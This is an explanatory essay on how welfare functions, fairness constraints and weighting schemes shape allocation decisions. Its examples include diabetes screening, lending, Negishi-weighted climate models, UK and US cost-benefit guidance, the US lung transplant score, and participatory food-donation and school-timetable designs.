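Tu and colleagues prove that if all participants are identical, a planner can maximise their average expected reward with a rule that ignores who is who. The same rule is also best under every welfare function in a broad class that includes maximin and the generalised Gini, because it gives everyone the same expected reward and so leaves no inequality to correct. The theorem covers only expected rewards, so the coin toss for the kidney would satisfy it.

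Both approaches have awkward consequences. *Assessing risky social situations* reports the complaint that a planner who values the toss for its own sake should want another toss as soon as the first has picked a winner. It also criticises averaging a concave function such as Σ log u over the possible outcomes. Suppose everyone can have a utility of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give everyone either 10 or 1. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 5.5, so people who care about expected utility all prefer it. The planner would refuse it because the average of log u is lower, even though everyone would be equally well off whichever way the coin landed.

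### What welfare implies for selection rates

A welfare function can also be used to judge the statistical criteria. Suppose a programme has one place and two candidates. The first has a utility of 10 and would gain 5 from the programme, while the second has a utility of 4 and would gain 3. Maximising total utility gives the place to the first. With α = 1, welfare is the sum of log utilities. Selecting the first would raise it by log(15/10) = 0.41 and selecting the second by log(7/4) = 0.56, so the second gets the place. Chen and colleagues show that when there are more places, the best policy is to rank everyone by this increase and select from the top.

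They applied the method to invented populations in which a protected group starts out worse off. In one, selection is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 to most people but between 0.2 and 1 to the protected group, as might happen if fewer of its members got a job after an interview. When 60% of people are selected overall, the best policy selects both groups at the same rate if α is 0.833, and selects the protected group at a higher rate if α is larger. Statistical parity is therefore a fairly modest requirement in this case, since the Nash product (α = 1) would select the protected group at the higher rate.

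In another population, selection would harm a third of the protected group, as when a mortgage ends in eviction. No value of α selects those people. If 80% of the whole population must be selected, no α produces equal selection rates, because that would require lending to people the loan would hurt. The exact thresholds depend on the invented utilities and on where zero is set, so 0.833 has no significance outside the example.

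### How equal rates can hurt everyone

Some parity constraints do more harm than just ruling out the best policy. Suppose a health service can test as many people as it likes for a disease. Testing someone with a 3% risk brings a net benefit of 1.5 points. Testing someone with a 1% risk brings a net loss of 0.5 points, because the person loses time and will probably learn nothing useful.

| | People at 3% risk | People at 1% risk | Tests under the best policy | Benefit | Tests at equal rates | Benefit |
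|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 120 | 70 | 105 |
| Group B | 60 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 85 |

Testing everyone at high risk and nobody else means testing 80% of A and 60% of B. To test 70% of each, the service has to turn away ten people in A who would benefit and test ten in B who would not. Both groups end up worse off and nobody is better off, so no welfare function that satisfies efficiency could rank the equal rates higher.

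Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, make this argument with survey data on diabetes risk among 18,000 US adults. Earlier medical research suggests that screening typically benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%, which includes 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would lower the cut-off for White patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Some White patients would have pointless tests, and some Asian patients would miss useful ones.

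Equalising error rates has a similar effect. With a single cut-off of 1.5%, screening misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Cut-offs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%, but the service would test some White patients at fairly low risk and turn away some Asian patients at fairly high risk.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, had already proved a more general result. They studied a classifier that draws a boundary between people who get a good outcome, such as a loan, and people who don't. A fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership can be associated with a person's distance from the boundary. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who get the good outcome.

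Tightening a fairness constraint moves the classifier's decision boundary, so some people gain a good outcome and others lose one. At some levels of the constraint, both groups end up with fewer good outcomes and the classifier fits its data less well. Hu and Chen found such levels in a standard set of census records. They prove that always preferring the "fairer" classifier will sometimes mean choosing one that is worse for both groups, though not that tighter constraints usually have this effect. This can happen because parity concerns only the gap between groups. A lender that accepts 50% of one group and 30% of another can close the gap by accepting 25% of each.

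Hu and Chen also infer the welfare weights that would justify a classifier's decisions, as economists have done for existing public policies.

The argument is much weaker when places are scarce. With only 100 tests in the invented example, the service could equalise rates by testing 50 high-risk people from each group, and every test would still go to someone at high risk. More often, scarcity means that helping one group more requires helping another less. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with $10,000 for rides to court, where Black residents live further away on average and so cost more to transport. Spending the money to prevent as many missed hearings as possible keeps 510 White and 220 Black residents out of jail, while giving each group half of the rides keeps 355 of each out of jail.

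The equal split prevents 20 fewer jailings in total but 135 more among Black residents, so it isn't worse for everyone. A planner who counts keeping a Black resident out of jail at least 1.15 times as much as keeping a White resident out would prefer the equal split.

### Replies to the welfare argument

Utilities are hard to measure. The 1.5% cut-off for diabetes screening is an estimate of the risk at which the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It may be too low for an hourly worker who loses a day's pay and too high for someone whose diabetes would otherwise go untreated for years. The welfare calculation relies on the same kinds of records as the statistical criteria. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated everyone's risk, and the errors were larger for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White ones. Maximising welfare with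 those estimates would deny useful tests to the people doctors had most often failed to diagnose.

Maximising total reward may also systematically sacrifice marginalised participants, as Tu and colleagues observe. More egalitarian functions don't fully solve this, because impartiality means their scores don't depend on who gets what. The scores therefore can't reveal discrimination between groups. Suppose two people in group A have 10 each and two in group B have 2 each. Every function in this section would give the same score if one person in each group had 10 and the other had 2.

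A designer can detect the difference by applying the function to group averages, which are 10 and 2 in the first case and 6 and 6 in the second. But averages don't show inequality within groups, so a designer who also cares about that has to check for it separately.

Equal treatment may also matter apart from its results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that a diabetes model that ignores race would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit, and would needlessly screen about 9% of White patients. They accept that someone might still think it wrong to base a medical decision on race. A welfare calculation can include some reasons for this view, such as the fear that race-based medicine encourages false beliefs about biology and makes patients distrust doctors. It cannot include a duty not to classify people by race, because that duty would hold even if breaking it made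 everyone healthier.

Hu and Chen also acknowledge reasons to limit inequality that a utilitarian calculation leaves out. They object that designers impose parity without stating those reasons or checking whether the groups they mean to help are better off. This objection is fair for diabetes screening, where tests are not scarce and the patient and doctor want the same thing, but in lending or policing, the institution and the person it makes decisions about often want different things.

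### Separate utilities for lenders and applicants

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, model that conflict by giving each side its own utility. A lender's utility is its expected profit, while an applicant's depends on whether they get a loan and whether they repay it. A social planner then scores the groups' average utilities, either by the gap between them (egalitarian) or by the utility of the worst-off group (Rawlsian).

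They tested this on two artificial datasets, two sets of real credit records and one set of records from hospital patients with sepsis. In each case they trained a model to predict the outcome, left it unchanged, and compared many rules for turning its scores into decisions. On the German credit records, under the Rawlsian definition of fairness, rules with different cut-offs for different groups kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Eliminating the gap between groups left less than 75%. The groups and predictions were the same, so the whole difference comes from the planner's definition of fairness.

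Gupta and colleagues found that rules offering the best combinations of accuracy and equal true positive rates often did poorly when scored by utility. This result is the experimental counterpart of Hu and Chen's theorem, but it depends on the utilities the researchers assigned. They chose plausible values for each setting without asking borrowers or patients, and they acknowledge that such values may be contested or badly estimated.

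They also tried replacing the sharp cut-off with a lottery in which the chance of a loan rises smoothly with the score. Randomising can produce combinations of profit and equality that lie between those of the available rules. If one cut-off gives a profit of 100 and a gap of 10 between groups, and another gives a profit of 80 and no gap, choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected profit of 90 and an expected gap of at most 5.

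A score from 0 to 1 measured the range of good compromises available with lotteries and with cut-offs. Under the egalitarian version, with one rule for all groups, lotteries raised the score on new data from 0.01 to 0.30 for one set of credit records, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 for the German records, and not at all for the sepsis patients. Under the Rawlsian version, lotteries changed the score by at most 0.02.

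These gains are all in expected utility, before the lottery is drawn. The bank can still make different decisions for two applicants with the same score, and Gupta and colleagues say that an organisation using such a lottery would have to explain and justify it.

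## Objectives that treat the present distribution as the right one

A planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities has to choose each person's welfare weight. The weights can be equal, or they can favour people who have less. A planner can also pick the weights that make the existing distribution optimal. Climate economists have done this for decades, mostly for practical reasons. Some common ways of valuing public projects have much the same effect without explicit weights.

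### How Negishi weights work

Economists use integrated assessment models, which join a simple model of the economy to one of the climate, to estimate how far countries should cut emissions. Several of these models divide the world into regions and maximise the sum of the regions' utilities. They assume that an extra dollar adds less to utility as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, a dollar adds about 1/c for someone who consumes c dollars a year, so it adds ten times as much in a region where people consume $5,000 a year as in one where they consume $50,000.

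If the two regions had equal populations and transfers were free, such a model would move money from the rich region to the poor one until both had 27,500 a head. Modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. Each region's weight is one divided by the utility that an extra dollar adds there:

weight = 1/u′(c), which equals c when u = log c.

The weights are then 50,000 and 5,000, and an extra dollar adds exactly 1 to the weighted total in either region. If x and y are consumption per head after a transfer, the model maximises

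50,000 × log x + 5,000 × log y, subject to x + y = 55,000.

At the optimum, another dollar must add the same amount to the objective in either region, so 50,000/x = 5,000/y. This gives x = 50,000 and y = 5,000, which is where the regions started. Had they started with 40,000 and 15,000, those would have been the weights, and that split would have been the optimum.

Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how modellers find the weights. They run the model once without weights or transfers, calculate the weights from each region's consumption in each period, and run it again with those weights. In RICE, one of the best-known of these models, the value of a dollar falls faster as consumption rises than it does under logarithmic utility, so the weights rise with consumption to the power 1.5. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*,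 reports that the weight for the United States in 2025 is roughly 70 times Africa's.

The method began as a computing shortcut. Negishi had proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum finds the outcome that competitive markets would reach from a given distribution of wealth. Lang explains that the method also gave climate modellers two results they wanted. It avoided transfers between regions, which they thought politically unrealistic, and it produced the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in money.

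Stanton's main objection is that the weights treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions, and that few people who use the results know this. Technical papers tend to describe the weighting as equalising the "shadow price of capital". One group of modellers that Stanton quotes was more frank, writing that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

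The models also apply diminishing returns inconsistently. They discount future dollars partly because people are projected to be richer by then, so a dollar spent cutting emissions now counts for more than a dollar of damage later. Within any one year, though, they value a dollar equally for someone with $5,000 and someone with $50,000, so damage to poorer people gets no extra weight.

RICE also recalculates its weights in every period. Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling show in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* that such weights lead to inefficient policies and discount the future too heavily in fast-growing countries. Negishi's original weights, which stay constant over time, don't have these problems.

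Stanton would accept several remedies. Modellers could keep the weights and explain them plainly, or publish results with and without them. They could maximise money instead of utility, which would at least drop diminishing returns across time as well as across regions. They could also use models that simulate the effects of policies without maximising welfare.

### Carbon prices with and without the weights

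Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights, and allowed no transfers between regions in either case. Prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Objective | Carbon price in 2025 | Total emissions compared with Negishi weights | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 everywhere | – | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one global price | $29 everywhere | about 5% lower | 2.93°C |
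| Equal weights, regional prices | $338 in the US, $199 in the EU, $32 in China, $10 in India, $5 in Africa | 21% lower | 2.60°C |

With equal weights and regional prices, cutting the last tonne lowers *utility* by about the same amount in every region. A dollar matters much less to an average American than to an average African, so the American price is 68 times the African price, close to the ratio of the Negishi weights. Emissions rise in the three poorest regions, but the cuts elsewhere outweigh the increase.

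The increase from $25 to $29 comes almost entirely from Africa, which has the highest climate damage relative to its economy and the fastest-growing population. When Lang gave Africa a weight of zero and kept the other regions' weights equal, the carbon price fell to nearly the Negishi level. Equal weights don't always lead to stricter policy. Lang proves that, in a model with a rich and a poor region, equal weights raise the uniform price only if the poor region would choose a higher price for itself than the rich region would. In RICE, Africa would choose $64 for 2025, the United States $30 and Russia $7.

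Under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is the average of the regions' preferred prices weighted by income, or "one dollar, one vote". The equal-weight price is roughly the average weighted by population. Suppose two regions have equal populations, and the richer one has an income of $50,000 and prefers a price of $30, while the poorer one has an income of $5,000 and prefers $64. The income-weighted price is about $33, compared with $47 when weighted by population.

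The weights matter less than the rate at which the model discounts future people's utility just because it comes later. Lang's figures use a rate of 1.5% a year. Cutting it to 0.1% raises the Negishi price from $25 to $100, a far bigger change than equal weights make to the uniform price. The results also come from a single model, which ignores inequality within each of its 12 regions.

Weights also affect the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, find that accounting for inequality multiplies it by about 2.5 when expressed in American dollars. The choice of currency matters because, with logarithmic utility, a loss of $10 to someone with $5,000 is as bad as a loss of $100 to someone with $50,000. The same harm therefore looks large in a rich country's dollars and small in a poor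 country's.

### What can be said for the weights

Some modellers say they use the weights only to simulate markets and never meant the results as moral advice. That is a fair use, but the results are labelled "optimal", and governments read them as recommendations.

A stronger defence is that the weights separate efficiency from redistribution, and that climate policy is a poor tool for redistribution. Under Lang's regional prices, for example, the last tonne cut costs $338 in the United States and $5 in Africa. If the United States paid an African country $100 to cut one more tonne, and cut one tonne less itself, it would save $238 and the African country would gain $95, with no difference to the climate. Unequal prices waste money whenever such payments are possible. They may also push polluting industry towards places with low prices, although border charges could limit that.

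This argument supports combining a single carbon price with payments to poorer countries. Negishi weights produce the single price but make the payments look worthless. If large transfers are impossible, a planner can add that as a constraint and still weight everyone equally, as Lang does. Stanton points out that transfers are possible, since rich countries already give aid and forgive debts.

The defence also depends on separating efficiency from distribution, which is hard to do. Richer people will usually pay more to avoid climate damage, so the efficient amount of emissions cuts depends on how wealth is distributed. A planner therefore can't work out that amount first and leave distribution for later.

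### Reading a society's values off its tax system

Negishi weights make the existing distribution of income optimal. Inverse-optimum weights do the same for an existing policy, usually the tax system. To find them, economists start from the actual taxes and work out which welfare weights would make those taxes optimal, which reverses the usual method of deriving the best taxes from a welfare function.

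Suppose a small tax rise on high earners would bring in $100 if nobody changed their behaviour. Some of them work less or shelter income, so it brings in only $60. The high earners are still worse off by about $100, because at the margin avoiding a tax costs nearly as much as paying it. The government could give the $60 to low earners. If it has set taxes exactly where it wants them, this change must be neither an improvement nor a loss, so

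60 × (weight of low earners) = 100 × (weight of high earners).

A dollar to a low earner then counts 1.67 times as much as a dollar to a high earner.

Using these weights as the objective for tax policy is circular, because any policy comes out as optimal under the weights derived from it. If the government cuts taxes on high earners until the same small rise would bring in $80, the ratio falls to 1.25, and an optimiser with the new weights will recommend the new, lower taxes. The method also assumes that the taxes reflect what society values, but they may result more from lobbying, habit or a mistaken view of how much people avoid tax.

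The weights still help reveal what a policy implies. If they gave a dollar more value in the middle of the income range than at the bottom, the government would need to explain why. Hu and Chen's method of inferring the weights behind a classifier's decisions is useful for the same reason.

They also measure how much it costs to redistribute money through taxes, which helps in judging other projects. Taxes in the first example can turn $100 from high earners into $60 for low earners. A project that costs high earners $100 and gives low earners $50 helps low earners less than the tax would, so even a strong egalitarian should prefer the tax. If the project gives low earners $70, the government can combine it with a tax cut that returns $100 to high earners and takes $60 from low earners. High earners end up where they started and low earners are $10 better off. This reasoning holds even for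 someone who disapproves of the existing taxes, but only if the government makes the tax change.

Anthoff and Emmerling suggest a more limited use of tax schedules. Their welfare function has one setting for inequality between regions and another for inequality over time. They note that economists can estimate the first from income taxes or charitable giving. They see no reason for the two settings to be equal, and previous estimates differ widely. Using a national tax schedule for a global problem also assumes that voters care as much about poor people abroad as about equally poor people in their own country, which may not be true.

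### Willingness to pay

Unweighted cost-benefit analysis has no explicit welfare weights. It adds up what people would pay for a project's benefits and subtracts the costs. This tends to favour richer districts, as in the earlier example of drivers' time.

Suppose a council can afford one noise barrier and has to choose between two districts of 1,000 people. The noise disturbs both equally. Residents of the first district have incomes of £70,000 and would each pay £500 for the barrier, while those in the second have incomes of £17,500 and would each pay £100. Measured by what residents would pay, the benefit is £500,000 in the first district and £100,000 in the second, so the barrier goes to the richer district.

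The usual justification is that the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. Stanton quotes the economist Amartya Sen's reply that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if the winners do pay, because everyone can judge the actual result without it, and unconvincing if they don't, because the losers get nothing from a payment that was only possible.

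Distributional weights are the standard remedy. They multiply each group's gains and losses by a number that is higher for poorer groups. In its 2026 guidance, the UK government sets the weight at

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If the national median is £35,000, the richer district has a weight of 0.41 and the poorer one 2.46.

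The choice of exponent can decide the result:

| Exponent | Benefit in the richer district | Benefit in the poorer district | Where the barrier goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | £500,000 | £100,000 | Richer |
| 1.0 | £250,000 | £200,000 | Richer |
| 1.3 | £203,000 | £246,000 | Poorer |
| 1.5 | £177,000 | £283,000 | Poorer |

These are realistic alternatives. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for the same quantity, and assumes 1.0 when calculating how much less to count benefits to richer people in the future. British officials therefore use one figure to compare people across time and another to compare people living at the same time.

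A high weight can also justify wasteful projects. With a weight of 2.46, a scheme that costs taxpayers on median incomes £100 and gives poorer people £50 of benefits would pass, since the weighted benefit is £123. Giving poorer people the £100 in cash would usually help them more. This is a good objection if the government would actually hand over the cash, but it is weak if the scheme is the only help on offer.

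### What official guidance says

The UK guidance permits weighting but does not make it routine. Officials must present weighted estimates beside unweighted ones so that decision-makers can see the difference. The analysis should be proportionate to the size of the effects on different groups. If the policy aims to redistribute, officials should estimate how the policy changes each group's welfare.

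The guidance also includes a method that doesn't depend on what each group can pay. Officials can estimate how a policy affects life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale and apply a standard price to each one-point change lasting a year. If the noise barrier raised satisfaction equally in both districts, it would have the same value in both.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing federal regulations, in 2023. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the new options the revision gave agencies, including weights based on how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. It had not yet rescinded the similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, its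 guidance on federal spending, when Robinson discussed the reversal in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

American economists had disagreed about the change. In *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft circular, Blomquist wanted the main estimates to use conventional market values, with effects on particular groups shown separately so that officials could weigh efficiency against distribution themselves. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, from the research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that many agencies could apply weights and that doing so counters a bias against people on low incomes. Showing both sets of figures, as the UK requires, partly satisfies both sides, but a separate table of effects doesn't change a ranking unless someone acts on it.

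### Bargaining from an unequal start

A welfare function can also build in the existing distribution by measuring gains from it. The Nash product has its origin in a theory of bargaining, where the planner multiplies each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement. With b for that baseline, the planner maximises

(u₁ − b₁) × (u₂ − b₂),

and discards any allocation that leaves someone below their baseline. Applied to the allocations (10, 2), (7, 4) and (5, 5), the rule can select any of them:

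| Baseline | (10, 2) | (7, 4) | (5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 20 | 28 | 25 | (7, 4) |
| (6, 0) | 8 | 4 | discarded | (10, 2) |
| (0, 3) | discarded | 7 | 10 | (5, 5) |

When the first person starts with 6, the equal split is ruled out because it would leave them 1 worse off. The allocation (7, 4) scores poorly because it gives them a gain of only 1. If the second person starts with nothing, the chosen allocation becomes (10, 2) once the first person starts with more than 4. The formula treats both people symmetrically, so someone who checked only the formula would find no bias.

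Such a baseline is useful in practice when people can reject an agreement. A country will probably refuse a treaty that leaves it worse off than no treaty, so the baseline helps to predict what the parties will sign. But it doesn't make the result fair, particularly if the first person has 6 because they took it from the second.

People can also disagree about what the baseline is. In *Coase Meets Negishi*, Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) compare climate policies under different property rights. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs the North $20 and spares the South $50 of damage. The cut is worth making whoever holds the right, but the South has to pay for it if the North has a right to pollute, and the North has to pay if the South has a right to be free of pollution. Lang and colleagues derive a set of welfare weights from each right. Both sets lead to efficient outcomes, but they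 divide the costs differently. Negishi weights correspond to a mixture of the two rights, so even this supposedly neutral choice includes a view about who should pay.

### Changing only the baseline

To test for this dependence, a designer can keep the options, their effects and people's needs the same, swap or change the starting positions, and check whether the recommended outcome changes too.

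| Objective | Change to the baseline | Recommendation before | Recommendation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi-weighted utility | Swap incomes of 50,000 and 5,000 | 50,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 and 50,000 |
| Equally weighted log utility, with free transfers | Swap incomes of 50,000 and 5,000 | 27,500 each | 27,500 each |
| Unweighted willingness to pay | Swap the two districts' incomes | Barrier in the first district | Barrier in the second district |
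| Product of gains | Replace (0, 0) with (6, 0) | (7, 4) | (10, 2) |

The designer has to let the procedure recalculate its weights and prices after the swap, as it would in normal use. If the old Negishi weights were kept, the model would recommend transferring 45,000 per person from the newly rich region to the newly poor one. This would look strongly egalitarian, but the model would only be restoring the distribution it was fitted to. The equivalent test for inverse-optimum weights is to change the tax system, infer the weights again, and check whether the new taxes are optimal under them.

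The direction of any change also matters. If the United States and Africa swapped incomes, Lang's equal-weight regional prices would change a great deal, but the richer region would still face the higher price. A recommendation that favours whoever starts ahead is a warning sign. Even then, the designer may have a good reason to respect the starting position, such as when one person earned their share under an agreement that both people accepted.

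The designer of a health funding formula could raise one district's past spending in the data, leave its residents' illnesses unchanged, and refit the formula. If the district's allocation rises, the formula is rewarding past spending. Raising the amount of illness instead should increase the allocation, because the residents would need more care.

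## Deciding who sets the trade-off

Testing a system against different starting positions can expose a weight that nobody chose openly, but somebody still has to choose a better one. That might be a committee of experts, the people the system affects, voters, or the engineer who writes the objective. They often disagree, and some know more than others about a weight's effects when they choose it.

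### A score for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for allocating donated organs. Its old rules for lungs sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. Since March 2023, it has ranked everyone on the lung waiting list by a composite score of up to 100 points, based on six attributes.

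*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) describes a public exercise that OPTN ran in 2020 to help set the weights. The 196 participants compared attributes in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). Suppose someone rates urgency as three times as important as biology, and biology as twice as important as distance. To be consistent, they would have to rate urgency as six times as important as distance, but they answer four. The method finds the weights that best fit all three answers, here 62% for urgency, 24% for biology and 14% for distance.

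Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of the participants and patients 31%, so Alcorn also averaged the results with equal weight for each of six groups.

| Attribute | Implied by the old rules | Public exercise | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
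| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The 81% weight is misleading because analysts calculated it by comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, the implied weight was far smaller, though still the largest. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the range it covers. The public exercise had a similar weakness, because participants had to say whether urgency mattered more than distance without being told how much urgency or how many miles.

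The groups also disagreed, and only transplant hospital staff put urgency first. When members of the general public weighed urgency only against survival after a transplant, they gave urgency 36% of the weight and survival 64%, almost the reverse of the old formula's 67% and 33%.

In the next stage, OPTN's lung committee gained a way to see what the weights would do. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searched for weights to meet a user's targets. A user could ask for as few deaths as possible, with a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. In this example, simulated deaths fell from 1,077 under the existing policy to 932.

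The researchers also calculated the fewest waiting-list deaths possible at each limit on distance. Giving distance more than about 10% of the score shortened journeys but sharply increased deaths, while giving it less lengthened journeys and saved few lives. The committee chose 10%, knowing roughly how many deaths and how much travel each option would involve. The choice was still a value judgement, since someone who cared little about travel costs would have accepted longer journeys to save a few more people.

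### What changed for patients

In the first year, transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. Other things, such as the number of donors, may also have changed, so comparing the two periods can't show how much of this came from the score.

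Patients with blood type O did worse at first. They can normally receive only type O lungs, which patients of every other blood type can also receive. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants Following Implementation of Lung* recorded a fall in transplants for type O patients from 308 to 276, while the median distance between hospitals rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles. In July 2023, OPTN discovered that the simulations behind the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types. The committee had relied partly on simulated transplant rates when it gave blood type a weight of only 5%.

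OPTN changed the points for each blood type that September. Three months later, its *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* reported an 11.6% rise in lung-only transplants for type O patients. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that access seems to have improved for short patients, women and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. It still finds disparities for people with type O blood and those with the most antibodies.

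### How the weights changed in 2026

The committee's weights lasted about three years. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented that more organs were going to patients out of ranked order since the new score began. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the board responded that November with an emergency vote to raise the weight for distance from 10% to 15% and shrink every other weight in proportion. The board hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the ranked order easier to follow.

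The lung committee was unanimously uneasy about this, partly because compliance was already improving. But it voted 9–0, with three abstentions, for this combination as the most responsible choice if the board insisted on acting immediately (OPTN, 2025).

The step from 10% to 15% understates the change, because the board also replaced the scale that converts miles into points. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor's hospital scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points. Suppose the nearer patient is sure to survive the next year without a transplant, and the two are otherwise alike. The farther patient used to rank first if they were expected to live less than about 275 days of that year without a transplant. Now the threshold is about 102 days. The scale hardly changed between 100 and 400 miles, so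 the change mainly disadvantages very sick people who live far from most donors.

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 and will lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently. A study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, reported in RT Magazine, estimated that the change would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients, with those who are hard to match, such as people with type O blood, losing more priority. In June, carers commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* asked the board to reverse the vote. They cited a letter from seventeen patient organisations objecting that the public had not been consulted first. HRSA also told OPTN to pause related work on composite scores until it had dealt with the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

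The board had a serious reason to act, since the weights don't determine who gets a lung if hospitals bypass the ranking. But the American Society of Transplantation, which supports the aim, commented that OPTN had given little information on how much of the rise the score had caused. Participants in the public exercise had also ranked distance last. People consulted about the weights have limited influence if a board can change them before consulting people again.

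### Asking the people affected

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave participants more direct control in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries and other organisations. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each built their own model of who should get a donation. They could choose between pairs of imaginary recipients and let a program infer how much weight they gave to factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently a recipient had received food. They could also write a scoring rule themselves.

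When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count. With ten possible recipients, each model's first choice gets nine points, its second gets eight, and so on. A choice between two described pantries is easier to interpret than a statement about whether poverty is "more important" than distance, because the descriptions include both quantities.

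In tests on past donations, the combined model sent more food to poorer areas without lengthening journeys much. The model also needed weights for the voters, and participants gave the charity's staff nearly half of the total vote and the recipient organisations about a quarter. Fewer than thirty people took part, and most of those who eat the food were represented only by the organisations that serve them. Such a panel can identify considerations that a designer has missed, but it can't establish what Pittsburgh's poorer residents would choose.

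Surveys reach more people. Many of them try to measure inequality aversion, which is the number α in the alpha-fairness formula. One method imagines taking a dollar from someone with $5,000 and giving it to someone with $1,000, with some of it lost on the way. The interviewer increases the loss until the respondent rejects the transfer. The smallest acceptable amount to arrive, as a share of the dollar, is

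(1,000/5,000)^α.

Someone who requires at least 20 cents to arrive has an α of 1, and someone who would accept as little as 4 cents has an α of 2.

*Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, by Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, collects 435 estimates of inequality aversion from 24 studies, some based on surveys and others on real policies. Estimates from whole tax systems or income distributions are mostly between 1 and 2. Estimates from transfers between particular people or groups, especially foreign aid, are usually below 1. At 1.5, a planner would accept the transfer even if only 9 cents of each dollar arrived, but at 0.7, at least 32 cents would have to arrive.

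People may judge a whole society differently from a payment that takes money from an identifiable person. Foreign aid reflects how much voters care about foreigners as well as how much they dislike inequality. Estimates drawn from existing taxes are circular in the same way as inverse-optimum weights, as Del Campo and colleagues acknowledge.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Any α between about 0.4 and 2.5 selects (7, 4) from the allocations (10, 2), (7, 4) and (5, 5), so a rough survey would be enough. In the earlier example, the chosen site for the noise barrier switches from the richer district to the poorer one at an exponent of about 1.16, and the surveys can't show whether the exponent should be higher or lower than that.

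### Boston's school timetable

Dimitris Bertsimas, who worked on the lung score, had earlier helped design an optimised plan that the public rejected. In 2017 Boston's school district asked him and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help revise its school hours. Schools share buses, so changing one school's start time affects others. The district wanted later starts for teenagers, who sleep badly when school begins early, and earlier finishes for young children. It also wanted lower costs and a fairer spread of the popular times.

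The plan did well by those measures. The share of high-school students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. But most schools' hours would have changed, and some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 a.m. and finished in the early afternoon. Parents protested that they couldn't rearrange their jobs and childcare, and the district withdrew the plan within weeks.

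Defenders of the plan pointed out that the old timetable had given richer and whiter schools more of the popular times, and that protests over-represent people with the time and confidence to protest. That's a fair reason not to treat the protest as a vote. But a 1.15 p.m. finish is also hard on a poor parent with fixed shifts, and an equal spread of start times across racial groups doesn't measure that hardship.

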